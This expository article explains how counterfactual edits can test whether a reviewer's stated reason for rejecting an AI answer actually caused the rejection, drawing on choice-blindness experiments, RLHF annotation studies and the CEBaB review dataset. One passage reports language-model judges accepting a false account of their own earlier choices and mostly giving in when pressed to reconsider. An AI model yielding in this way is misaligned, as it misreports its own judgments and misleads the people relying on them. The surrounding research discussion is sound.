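# Counterfactual edits as a test of a reviewer's stated reason for rejecting an AI output

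## What the test is and what question it answers

A counterfactual edit changes one property of a text and leaves everything else as it was. Researchers use such edits to find out what a verdict on the text depended on, by changing a property, asking for the verdict again and comparing the two verdicts. In this test, the text is an AI system's output, the verdict is a human reviewer's rejection, and the property is the fault the reviewer gave as the reason.

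In an invented case, a woman tells a medical chatbot that she has taken ibuprofen every day for three weeks for back pain, and asks whether she can continue. The chatbot's six-paragraph answer explains that long daily use can cause stomach bleeding and kidney damage, lists the warning signs, and tells her in the last paragraph to stop and see a doctor. The developers score answers with an objective, an automatic measure that here covers medical accuracy and completeness, and this answer scores near the top. A reviewer still rejects it as condescending. His reason is plausible, since the answer opens with "As you would know if you had read the packet" and closes with "Hopefully that is simple enough to follow."

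The reviewer called the answer "condescending", but he may have rejected it for another reason. Another obvious fault is that a worried person has to read five paragraphs before learning what to do. Perhaps that annoyed him, and "condescending" was the word that came to mind. We can't tell from the outside, because the text, verdict and explanation would be the same in either case.

Developers have a practical interest in telling them apart. When a person rejects an output that scored well, the rejection is evidence that the objective fails to measure something people care about, and the reviewer's explanation seems to show what that is. So the developers add a new value dimension, in this case respect for the person asking. But suppose the late advice was what put the reviewer off. After retraining, the system produces six courteous paragraphs with the advice still at the end, and he rejects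 those too. The new criterion does not address the rejection that prompted it, and the developers wrongly believe they have closed the gap. Annotators of AI answers have written justifications for choices they never made, so this can happen without anyone lying.

### The procedure

1. Record the verdict and the reason, in the reviewer's own words, before anyone touches the text. It helps to show him the unedited answer a second time as well. If he accepts on a second reading what he rejected on the first, he has produced a verdict flip (a change from reject to accept, or the reverse) without any edit at all.
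2. Turn the reason into something an editor can change. "Condescending" is an impression, and an editor needs words to work on. The reviewer marks the passages that gave him the impression, here the opening and closing lines, and the condescension in those lines becomes the named feature. If he can mark nothing, the reason is too vague to test in this form.
3. Make the removal edit, a rewrite that takes out the named feature and leaves the rest alone. The opening becomes "The packet advises against taking it for this long", and the close becomes "Hopefully that answers your question." The medical content, its order and its length stay as they were.
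4. Check the edit. Someone who did not write it compares the two versions and confirms that the condescension has gone and that nothing else went with it. Any other difference is an off-target change. (A placebo edit, a rewrite of similar size that keeps the condescension, measures what editing does by itself.)
5. Collect verdicts again, from the same reviewer or from a fresh panel, meaning people who have seen neither the original output nor its rejection. A fresh panel needs the original too, with each member judging one version, since nobody yet knows what these people make of it.
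6. Compare the verdicts on the two versions. If rejection turns into acceptance, the stated reason has evidence behind it. If it does not, the reason may be false, or it may be one of several that would each have been enough.

The choice of reviewer in the fifth step affects what the test shows. The original reviewer remembers calling the answer condescending, and he may accept the polite version just to stay consistent. Fresh reviewers don't have that motive, but they never gave the reason, so their verdicts show how condescension affects readers in general and only indirectly how it affected him. Neither option repeats the first decision. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, which describes the same kind of test on language models, Rastogi (2026) points out that asking again produces a second decision.

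The result of an edit can also depend on what the editor puts in place of the fault. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a collection of restaurant reviews that crowdworkers edited one aspect at a time, illustrates its design with a toy review, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", rated four stars out of five. The rating rises to five whether the waiter is made friendly or left out. But making the lobster terrible lowers the rating to two stars, while leaving it out lowers the rating only to three. In the ibuprofen answer, an editor who replaces the sneer with "I'm sorry your back has been so painful" removes condescension but also adds sympathy. If the reviewer then accepts the answer, the added sympathy may be the reason. A neutral replacement avoids this problem.

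An addition edit starts instead with an answer that the reviewer accepted. This might be a short reply to the same question, with the opening "Stop taking it and see your doctor". The editor adds the two condescending lines, and the reviewer judges the answer again.

The names can be confusing when the complaint is about an omission. If a reviewer rejects an answer because it never mentions the dose, the editor corrects the answer by adding the dose. This still counts as a removal edit because it removes the fault.

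### Present, operative, good

A stated reason is operative if the feature it cites helped cause the verdict, so that changing the feature changes the verdict or its probability. A rationalization is a stated reason for a verdict that something else produced.

A rationalization can be sincere, and it can accurately describe the text. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), someone thinks there are two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. This person may believe in both reasons but act on only one. The case is central to Donald Davidson's argument that the reasons people act on are causes of what they do. Similarly, a reviewer can wholeheartedly believe that an answer is condescending and that condescension is bad without either belief having caused him to reject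 it, so questioning him more closely may not help much.

People tend to confuse three questions: whether the answer is condescending, whether its condescension caused the rejection, and whether condescension is a good reason to reject a medical answer.

Careful readers can debate whether the answer is condescending from the text alone, without any edit. They should do so early, because the check takes little effort and complaints can be plainly wrong. When Rastogi had language models choose among candidates and say what a rejected candidate's profile lacked, about 32% of the specific complaints named something the profile contained. Those judges were models, so the figure doesn't show how often people make this mistake.

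A reviewer can be wrong about an output and still correctly state why they rejected it. Othello kills Desdemona because he believes she has been unfaithful. She has not, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, his belief still explains what he did. Similarly, a reviewer might reject an answer as condescending because they mistake an innocent "simply stop taking it" for a sneer. The phrase caused the rejection, so rewording it would flip the verdict, even though the answer is not condescending. The developers would learn that readers can misjudge the phrase, but the flip would not be evidence that their system talks down to people.

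No edit can settle whether the reason is a good one, because that is a matter of values. Suppose the reviewer is a nurse who finds the sentence explaining what kidneys do condescending, and he accepts the answer once that sentence is removed. His reason was operative, but many patients need that sentence, and a criterion that penalised it would make the system worse for them. Now suppose he rejected the answer only because of the late advice. Being condescending to a patient is still a good reason to reject an answer, and the developers may want a criterion against it on its merits, but they shouldn't expect that criterion to satisfy this reviewer.

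So the edit tests only whether the stated reason caused the rejection. Developers ultimately want to know more than that, but they can't answer this causal question by reading the explanation more carefully.

### What removal shows and what addition shows

Lawyers have long used the reasoning behind the removal edit in the but-for test, where they ask whether the outcome would have happened but for a given factor. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), an employment discrimination ruling, the U.S. Supreme Court described the test as a direction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes". If the reviewer accepts the polite version, his rejection depended on the condescension, which is usually described as being necessary for that rejection. Condescension need not be necessary for rejections in general, since he may reject other answers for being wrong.

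The addition edit gives evidence of sufficiency. If adding the two lines makes him reject an answer that he had accepted, they are enough for a rejection in that context. The same lines might lead him to reject a curt reply about ibuprofen but not a warm and thorough one.

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define both notions as probabilities, and their definitions show exactly which cases each one covers. Put in terms of the example, they are:

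- probability of necessity = P(he would accept it if it were polite | it is condescending and he rejected it)
- probability of sufficiency = P(he would reject it if it were condescending | it is polite and he accepted it)

The bar means "given that". Necessity concerns answers that have the fault and were rejected, which is where a removal edit starts. Sufficiency concerns answers that lack the fault and were accepted, which is where an addition edit starts. Tian and Pearl note that neither quantity determines the other, so a team that has run only removal edits can't infer what addition edits would have shown.

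A feature can score high on necessity and low on sufficiency, or the reverse. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women", which a good hate-speech detector should flag. The word "women" is close to necessary, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, but it is far from sufficient, because merely mentioning women should not trigger the detector. A feature can also be neither necessary nor sufficient. In an example from *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022), adding or removing the word "Titanic" would not change a text's label. If adding or removing condescension likewise made no difference to this reviewer's decisions, his stated reason would look very much like a rationalization.

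### When more than one fault is at work

Suppose a reviewer rejects any answer that talks down to people, and also any answer that leaves its advice to the end. He rejects an answer that does both. An editor removes the two condescending lines but leaves the advice at the end, in the sixth paragraph, and the reviewer rejects the answer again. This second rejection doesn't show that condescension played no part in the first, because either fault is enough for him to reject an answer.

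This is overdetermination, where two or more faults would each suffice for rejection, so removing only one doesn't change the decision. The stock example, which *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) works through, is a forest fire. An arsonist drops a match and lightning strikes, and either alone would have burned the forest down. The fire still happens if only one is removed, so the but-for test identifies neither as a cause. The paper's remedy is to look for dependence under a contingency. If the arsonist had not dropped his match, for example, the fire would depend on the lightning.

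An editor can move the advice to the first paragraph and then see whether changing the tone affects the reviewer's verdict. Two suspected faults, each either present or fixed, give four versions of the answer. The pattern of verdicts across them depends on which faults, if any, affect the reviewer's decision.

| Version of the answer | Either fault is enough for him | It takes both faults | Only late advice bothers him |
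|---|---|---|---|
| Condescending, advice last (the original) | reject | reject | reject |
| Polite, advice last | reject | accept | reject |
| Condescending, advice first | reject | accept | accept |
| Polite, advice first | accept | accept | accept |

The ordinary removal edit takes out the condescension and leaves a polite answer with the advice last. A reviewer who rejects answers for either fault will still reject this one, and so will a reviewer who objects only to late advice and whose complaint about condescension was a rationalization. The condescending answer with the advice first distinguishes the two, because only the first reviewer rejects it. An editor could also produce that version by adding the condescending lines to the polite answer with the advice first, so an addition edit can detect a cause that a removal edit has missed.

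A variant of the problem depends on the order of events. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (Woydt, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) uses the philosophers' example of Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it, so her throw fails the but-for test even though it broke the bottle. Similarly, a reviewer may be put off by a condescending first line and reject the answer without reading further. If an edit removes the condescension, he reads on, finds the advice in the sixth paragraph, and rejects the answer for that instead. The edit then shows no change, even though the condescension caused the original rejection. Woydt and colleagues identify Suzy's throw as a cause by holding Billy's miss fixed. The corresponding method here is to show the reviewer, in both versions,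 only as much of the answer as he read the first time.

In the forest fire example, *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* counts the match and the lightning each as a cause, while the definition that Woydt and colleagues adopt counts the pair as the cause and each one as a part of it. This difference matters little to the developers. Under either definition, if they add a criterion for tone alone, a reviewer could still reject the next answer for giving its advice late, even though the reviewer's stated reason was operative.

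Partial causes are easier to detect. The reviewer might accept a condescending answer that got to the point, or a polite one that was slow to do so, but reject an answer with both faults. Fixing either fault would then change his verdict, so each was a but-for cause. The Supreme Court's example is a collision that happened because one driver ran a red light and the other failed to signal a turn. For such a reviewer, removing the two condescending lines from the rejected reply flips the verdict, but adding them to an accepted reply that puts its advice first does not.

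Condescension might also lower the reviewer's opinion of the answer without deciding the verdict, so that he rejects the polite version too, though with less conviction. A yes-or-no verdict hides this effect, but a rating scale, or the share of a panel that rejects the answer, can show it. The definition of an operative reason includes the words "or its probability" to cover such cases. American discrimination law recognizes something similar. Since 1991, a plaintiff can sometimes win by showing that a trait such as sex was a "motivating factor" in a decision, even if it was not a but-for cause.

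All of this assumes someone has thought of the late advice. An editor can repair only the faults someone has noticed, and a real answer may have others. When a removal edit doesn't change the verdict, the natural next step is to ask the reviewer for his reason again. If he now says the advice comes too late, that complaint is a good candidate for the next edit, but it starts with no more evidence than "condescending" did.

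## AI feedback annotators who justified an answer they had not chosen

Developers train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They pay annotators to read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, then adjust the chatbot towards the kind of answer people pick. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recruited 50 people through the website Prolific to do this task and secretly swapped some of their choices.

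Each participant judged 20 pairs of short answers from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic had collected for AI training. After ten of the choices, a new page showed one answer under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and the participant had to justify the choice. Six times this was the answer they had picked, and four times it was the one they had rejected. The page left out the other answer and any label such as A or B, so participants could notice a swap only by remembering what they had read.

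The 50 participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps and missed the other 91.0% (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%). Of the 50, 39 missed all four of theirs. The interval is probably a little too narrow because it treats the swaps as 200 independent trials, although each participant had four and 11 people made all the detections. Justifications for undetected swaps were about as long as those for real choices and took about as long to write.

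In one trial, a user had asked why people call Lucifer the "morning star". The participant chose an answer that traced the name to Venus, which shines like a bright star in the morning and which people came to associate with the Devil. The justification page instead showed the answer the participant had rejected, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet and the brightest object in the night sky apart from the moon and the sun. The participant praised its "specific and accurate information" and cited the line about the brightest object. That line is inaccurate, because the sun is not in the night sky. It also appeared in the rejected answer, so it can't be why the participant preferred the other one.

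Not every undetected swap produced an invention this clear. Wu sorted all 200 justifications by which answer their content matched:

| Kind | What the justification refers to | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | The swap itself | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Accepted | Content of the answer on the page, which the participant had turned down | 42 | "It provides a clear list of steps", when only that answer had a list |
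| Recall | Content of the answer the participant had really chosen | 69 | Praise for extra detail about Columbus's aims, which the answer on the page lacked |
| Generic | Nothing specific to either answer | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

Only the 42 Accepted justifications, 21% of the swaps, are clear inventions. In the larger Recall group, annotators praised details that were no longer on the screen. Wu takes this as a sign of implicit memory, though some annotators may have written from memory without rereading the page. In either case they were describing the answer they had chosen, and their stated reason may have been true. So the 91% measures how often people failed to object, and the share who made up a reason could be much lower. The sorting is also less certain than the detection count. Language models did it, with manual checks, and a second round of review moved 13 justifications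 out of the Accepted group or between the others.

### Stockings, a novel and a card trick

Wu's experiment builds on two earlier ones. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) ran what looked like a consumer survey in a shop, asking 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had played a part.

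A less famous study in the same paper is closer to a removal edit. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students an excerpt from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read it without a passage describing the mess in the baby's crib. Removing the passage made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, with averages differing by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said it had increased the impact. Unlike a reviewer who brings up condescension, though, the students had not brought up the crib themselves.

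Students who had not seen the passage predicted that it would have increased the impact, much as those who had read it said it did. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people answer such questions from general beliefs about what tends to affect readers or shoppers, not by observing the cause in their own minds. On this account, people get the cause right when it is both noticeable and plausible. A sneer in the first line of a medical answer is both, so if it caused the rejection, the reviewer would probably name it. But he might also name it if something else were the cause.

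The studies are a limited guide to how often people misjudge the causes of their responses, because Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected this to happen. They also acknowledge that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a recent philosophical reply, objects to the usual reading of the stockings study, arguing that introspection is not supposed to detect the causes of a decision. If so, the shoppers' introspection may have worked well, but a developer who wants to know the cause would still not learn it from introspection.

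The stockings study also can't identify which individuals gave a false reason. Position influenced the group, but any particular shopper might have picked the rightmost pair anyway. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces each and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter slid the photograph the participant had not chosen over to them, and the participant picked it up and explained the choice.

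The researchers excluded two people who saw through a badly performed trick, which left 354 swaps. Participants noticed 46 of these at the time, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed. Even people who had unlimited time and saw the less similar pairs of faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness and later described it, in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know* (2006), as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's research.

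Some explanations could not have been true of the original choice, as when someone who had picked a blonde woman said he liked her dark hair. Others could only have been about the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her for her smile. The two kinds correspond to Wu's Accepted and Recall groups, respectively. The researchers also described the experiment as a hypothetical to participants who had noticed no swap, and 84% of them thought they would have spotted one.

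### How much a fluent reason is worth

Johansson and colleagues had independent raters, who did not know which choices had been swapped, score the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty. They found no difference on any of the three between explanations of swapped choices and explanations of real ones. Detail and confidence would be evidence that a person knows why they made a choice only if real explanations showed them more often than invented ones. So a developer who reads a specific, confident paragraph about condescension can't treat those qualities as evidence that condescension caused the rejection. The paragraph is still useful because it names a feature that an editor can change.

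The experiments don't show how often people invent reasons in ordinary life. People who fail to notice a swap are in the unusual position of having to explain a choice they never made. The man who reviewed the ibuprofen answer was explaining a verdict he had really given, and the answer in front of him never changed. If he knew his real reason, nothing stopped him from giving it. Johansson and colleagues considered whether people usually invent reasons even for real choices, but they called this a radical reading and had no way to tell which explanations of real choices were true.

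Many of Wu's participants also seem not to have cared much which answer won. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, compared with about 50% for random choices. The labels are themselves unreliable, but agreement this low suggests that many pairs were close calls. A reviewer who rejects an answer because it insulted the user may have a stronger opinion and remember it better.

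Using AI judges instead of people does not remove the problem. Wu told fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025 that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. Nine went along with this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so 4.1% to 33.0% of the time. Some models were more likely to go along when they could not see their earlier reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Wu also tested describing the choice correctly but pressing the models to reconsider. Among the thirteen models that received a clean version of this test, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%.

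### People who noticed and said nothing

The word "blindness" may be too strong. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly wrote that they had not chosen that answer. By a looser standard that also counts responses to a questionnaire after the task, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine of them described the manipulation in the questionnaire but had not objected to any swap during the task.

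*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) used an eye tracker to look for this kind of silent noticing, since pupils widen when people are surprised. In two experiments, 64 participants chose between photographs or faces on a computer, which swapped eight of their choices. Pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the participant reported the swap, and some participants later said they had noticed swaps but kept quiet. A participant may assume that they pressed the wrong key, or may not want to accuse an experimenter sitting in the room.

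Grassi and colleagues' evidence is less conclusive than they say. In their first experiment, only 11 participants provided data on swaps that they reported neither at the time nor later, so comparisons involving those trials have little statistical power. An eye-tracking study by the original choice-blindness researchers, still unpublished when they described it in 2013, had found the opposite result, with no pupil widening on undetected swaps. A different measure gives Grassi and colleagues some support. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) altered people's answers to political questions in Argentina and found that people were less confident in the altered answers, even when they had not detected the change.

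If people notice that an answer is not the one they chose but stay silent, they know their own choices better than the detection rates suggest, which would weaken the case that people lack insight into their decisions. It would do less to show that their explanations are reliable, because someone who suspects a mistake and still writes a plausible justification has given a reason that did not produce their choice. Telling annotators that errors happen and that they should report them might bring out some of what they noticed, but it would not help people who had missed the change.

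### Asking the same person again

A false belief about a past choice can change the next one. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues repeated the card trick with 40 people and then showed them every pair of faces again, with no swaps. People chose the face they had first chosen 93.3% of the time after an ordinary trial, 56.6% after a swapped trial, and 43.8% after a swap they had not noticed. In that last case, they chose the face they had originally turned down more than half the time.

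The comparison between all swapped and all ordinary trials is safer, because people with weak preferences may be both less likely to notice a swap and more likely to change their minds anyway, which would exaggerate the effect among undetected swaps. Another possible explanation was that people came to like the swapped-in face because they had spent longer looking at it. To check, the researchers had 20 people hold the rejected face for ten seconds without any pretence that they had chosen it. These people stuck with their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with about 62% for a group who had experienced the swap. Believing that they had chosen the face, or explaining why, seems to have had an effect beyond that of the extra looking.

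Something similar happens with written answers. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants who had accepted an altered answer to a questionnaire later answered a memory questionnaire about the same statement. Their new answer differed from their original one 70% of the time, nearly always in the direction of the alteration, compared with 19% for unaltered statements. It is less clear whether such changes spread to larger decisions. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered Swedish voters' answers to a political survey and reported a shift in how they intended to vote, but Rieznik and colleagues found no such shift in Argentina.

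In a test of the ibuprofen answer, the reviewer might be wrong about why he rejected it, even though nobody would lie to him about his verdict. Suppose he rejected it because the advice came late. Once he has written "condescending" and perhaps defended the word to a colleague, he may come to believe that the tone bothers him. He then reads the polite version with that belief in mind and accepts it. Tone may have decided this second verdict, even though it had nothing to do with the original rejection.

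This is a conjecture, since the experiments planted false beliefs about what people had chosen, not about why they had chosen it. Researchers also don't know what causes the effect. *The right face at the wrong place* lists several possible causes, including changes in memory and a wish to be consistent. But any of these could also affect a reviewer who remembers his own explanation, so his second verdict may partly reflect having explained the first. Reminding him of his stated reason just before he reads the edited answer would probably make this worse, and a fresh panel would avoid it.

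## Restaurant reviews edited one aspect at a time and rated again

A fresh panel can test a reason only if changing one feature of a text changes how strangers respond to it. Abraham and colleagues showed on a large scale that such edits can change readers' ratings, using CEBaB, the collection of restaurant reviews behind the earlier toy example about lobster and a rude waiter. They built CEBaB to test methods for explaining language models' predictions, but it contains the human-written edits and human ratings of each version that a test of a reviewer's reason also needs.

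### Editing, checking and rating

Abraham and colleagues started with reviews that diners had posted on the booking site OpenTable in 2010. In early 2022 they hired workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents per edit and 35 cents for every ten texts they labelled or rated. The work had three phases:

1. **Editing.** A worker received a review and a goal for one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise). The goal was to make the aspect positive, make it negative, or hide what the diner thought of it, while leaving everything else as it was.
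2. **Checking.** Five workers labelled the aspect in the finished text as positive, negative or "can't tell". A label counted if at least three of them chose it.
3. **Rating.** Five workers gave the whole text between one and five stars.

The editing turned 2,299 original reviews into 15,089 texts, counting the originals. In one original that Abraham and colleagues reproduce, a diner complains that the restaurant overbooked, ignored the reservation time and put the party on a wait list. All five checkers labelled the service negative. Four raters gave the review one star and the fifth gave it two. An editor asked to make the service positive wrote that the restaurant "honored our reservations", and the median rating rose to three stars.

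In 99% of edits, the majority label matched the editor's goal, and 88% of all texts received a majority star rating. The checkers were not fully independent, since Abraham and colleagues found 642 cases in which a worker had checked their own edit, but removing those labels affected the majority in only 24 cases.

The 99% figure covers only the aspect that the editor meant to change. To keep the other aspects constant, Abraham and colleagues calculated effects from pairs of texts from the same review that differed in their label for only one aspect. This excludes edits that improve the food as well as the service, but only where labels exist, and just 9,541 of the 15,089 texts have labels for noise. The labels also don't cover anything outside the four aspects. One text called the food "disgusting and very unreasonable", praised the staff and complained about foul bread. The version without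 the food complaints kept only the praise for the staff, and the rating rose from two stars to five. "Unreasonable" may have referred to the price, in which case the edit also removed a complaint about price that no label would show.

### What the edits did to the ratings

The individual effect of an edit is the edited text's rating minus the original's. For the overbooked restaurant, it is 3 − 1 = 2 stars. The average effect is the mean of the individual effects across all pairs with the same kind of change. Abraham and colleagues report these averages, in stars:

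| Aspect | Complaint removed | Complaint replaced with praise | Praise removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.37 | +1.84 | −1.02 |
| Service | +0.91 | +0.98 | −0.53 |
| Ambiance | +0.91 | +0.93 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.48 | +0.72 | −0.47 |

Complaints about food lowered ratings the most and complaints about noise the least. For food, service and ambiance, removing a complaint changed the rating more than removing praise did.

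Some of the pairs contain two edited texts instead of an original and an edit. In the toy example, the version with terrible lobster and the version with no lobster form such a pair. This pair counts as removing a food complaint, even though the diner praised the lobster and an editor invented the complaint. The averages therefore mix complaints that diners made with complaints that editors wrote. In a test of a rejected AI answer, by contrast, the removal edit always removes a fault that a reviewer found in the system's own output.

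Abraham and colleagues also calculated the effects with only two verdicts, which is closer to accepting or rejecting an answer. They counted one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive, and left out three-star texts. Removing a food complaint then has an average effect of 0.49, which means that among 100 pairs, flips from negative to positive outnumber flips the other way by 49. The effect is 0.20 for service, 0.18 for ambiance and 0.04 for noise. Removing a service complaint adds almost a full star on average but changes far fewer verdicts.

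### Removing a fault and replacing it with a virtue

Removing a complaint tests whether it lowered the rating. If the complaint is replaced with praise, the rating may rise because the complaint is gone or because the praise was added, and the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

Another review in the collection says that a restaurant is not really Italian, that the pizza and spaghetti were bad and that the service was rude. Its median rating is one star. The rating stays at one star when an editor deletes either the food complaint or the service complaint. It rises to three stars when the review instead calls the food delicious, and to two when it instead calls the service nice.

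The replacements don't prove that the two complaints caused the low rating, because delicious pizza could raise a restaurant's rating even if the bad pizza had not lowered it. Nor do the removals prove that the complaints had no effect. The complaints that remain after a removal may be enough for one star by themselves, which would be a case of overdetermination. One star is also the bottom of the scale, so raters had no way to record a slight improvement. A version without either complaint would help, but CEBaB's editors changed only one aspect at a time.

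Another problem with removal is that readers can fill in what the text no longer mentions. After the editor deleted the mentions of disgusting food and foul bread, three of the five checkers said they couldn't tell what the food was like, but the other two labelled it positive. For those two, the removal was in effect a replacement. *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a study of explanations by language models, notes that if an editor deletes a person's race from a question but leaves the name, a model may infer the race from the name. Stating a different race makes this less likely, because the model can use the stated race instead of guessing.

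This is a reason to replace some features instead of deleting them, ideally with something neutral, as in the ibuprofen answer. Automatic editing tools may not offer neutral replacements. The tool in *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) is designed to turn a complaint about one aspect into praise, or praise into a complaint, while checking that the opinions about other aspects are preserved.

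When editors removed praise for the food, ratings fell by 1.02 stars, more than twice the 0.47 stars that praise would seem to be worth if we subtracted the other two food figures, 1.84 and 1.37. The three averages come from different sets of pairs (898 for replacing complaints, 1,316 for removing them and 1,291 for removing praise), so the difference between two of them may partly reflect which reviews each set contains. *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), which edits research papers to test programs that predict paper acceptance, gives the same warning. It compares removals with placebo edits only on the 93 papers that had both, because subtracting the overall averages would compare 102 papers with a different set of 184. A developer who wants to compare a neutral rewrite with a warm one should likewise make both from the same answer.

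### From an average to a single rating

An average effect doesn't show that an aspect decided any particular rating. Removing a noise complaint raised ratings by 0.48 stars on average, which could mean that about half the reviews gained a star and the rest gained nothing. The average could also include reviews whose ratings fell. When an editor added "Overly loud in dining area" to the review of the overbooked restaurant, its median rating rose from one star to two. The complaint is unlikely to have made the restaurant sound better, so the rise probably reflects ordinary variation among raters.

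*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examined 711 CEBaB texts rated by ten of the workers and found that two people rating the same text differed by 0.67 stars on average, which is more than the average effect of removing a noise complaint. Taking the majority of five ratings reduces the effect of this disagreement for each text, and averaging over hundreds of pairs reduces it much further. A developer with one rejected answer has only one pair, so they need many more than five people to judge it.

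Results also vary with the editor. Abraham and colleagues had 176 pairs of edits in which the same review was rewritten twice with the same goal, and the majority ratings of the two versions usually differed by no more than one star. They reasonably describe this as a minor problem for the dataset as a whole, but removing a service complaint also changes the rating by about one star on average. In a test of a single answer, one editor's choice of words could therefore matter as much as the fault itself, so there is good reason to have a second editor write another version.

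Many of the edits were also large. Abraham and colleagues counted the character changes between the two versions of a text and divided by the length of the longer one. The results cluster around 0.28 and 0.77, where 0 means no change and 1 means a complete rewrite. The edits are large partly because the reviews are short. Cutting only the complaints about the disgusting food and the foul bread removed about 60% of that review. Still, larger edits allow more off-target changes, and CEBaB has no placebo edits for comparison. The two condescending lines in the ibuprofen answer are a small part of its six paragraphs, so an editor could change them and leave much more of the text intact.

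### Raters judged the sentiment of a review

CEBaB's raters judged how positive a text was, not whether they approved of it themselves, so a well-written review of an awful restaurant should get one star. This makes large effects unsurprising, because a diner who writes that the food was terrible has already stated part of the verdict the raters are trying to identify. In one pair, "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" became "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and the rating went from one star to five. This edit is labeled as removing a complaint about ambiance, but it reversed the diner's whole verdict.

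The ibuprofen answer contains no such verdict, so the reviewer has to form his own. He might weigh the answer's tone against its accuracy, its length and the position of the advice. The size of the effects in CEBaB is therefore a poor guide to how much an edit would change his verdict.

No one asked the raters for their reasons either. Abraham and colleagues chose the four aspects in advance, and editors changed them whether or not any rater cared about them. CEBaB therefore can't show that a rater's stated reason affected the rating. It does show that ordinary workers can change a feature on request, that other people can confirm the change, and that ratings change as a result. If a rater had given a review two stars "because of the noise", removing the noise complaint and asking for a new rating would have tested that reason.

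### What a truer counterfactual would be

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticize CEBaB most directly in *LIBERTy*. They object that its texts are short and simple, that it covers just four aspects, and that human edits only approximate the review a diner would have written after a different meal. For example, someone who had enjoyed the food might also have forgiven the slow service or written less about it.

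They instead generate the texts from an explicit model of what causes what. In one of their three datasets, a program gives an imaginary job applicant traits such as gender, education and work experience, and the language model GPT-4o writes a personal statement from them. To make a counterfactual, the program changes one trait and recalculates every trait that depends on it. GPT-4o then writes a new statement from the same template and background details. The texts average more than 300 words. People who compared the pairs rated them 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both in parallel worlds.

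Toker and colleagues also found that the choice of counterfactual can change which explanation method looks best. In earlier work on CEBaB, the best method was to have a language model edit the text and measure how the prediction changed. On their own datasets, that method had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best alternative. They suggest that models score well on CEBaB by imitating human editors, since both make small changes to the existing words. This is plausible, but their texts are also longer than CEBaB's and have a more complicated causal structure, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human editing.

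The objection to human edits matters much less when the aim is to test a reviewer's reason. The reviewer responded to the words in front of him, and the developers want to know how he would respond if some of them were different, not what a more polite chatbot would have written. In the job-applicant dataset, changing the applicant's gender can also change their education, because the program treats gender as a cause of education. If a reviewer had complained only about gender, the change in education would be off-target. The objection about short, simple texts is more relevant, because an editor has more to keep constant in a long answer and can more easily miss something.

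### Whether language models can do the checking and rating

Language models could make this work cheaper by replacing some of the workers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* compares a model with each human annotator in turn to see which agrees better with the remaining annotators. A model passes if it does about as well as, or better than, at least half of the annotators. Five of the six models passed at labelling the aspects in CEBaB, and all six passed at giving star ratings. But none passed at comparing two conversations with chatbots, which is much closer to reviewing an AI answer. That dataset had only 120 items, which makes the test harder to pass, and the models date from 2024.

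A later study, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), tried 18 models on 20 datasets with a revised version of the test and found that success still depends heavily on the task. Even with the best of five ways of prompting each model, the models passed in only 47.3% of the model-dataset combinations. A developer could reasonably try using a model to check that the condescension has gone, after comparing its labels with those of a few people. Replacing the panel with a model would require separate evidence that it accepts and rejects medical answers much as people do.

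## Verdicts that held after the stated reason was removed: moral judgments and hiring

Unlike CEBaB's raters, participants in a well-known experiment on moral judgment gave reasons for their verdicts. An interviewer then argued that none of those reasons applied, but most participants kept their verdict.

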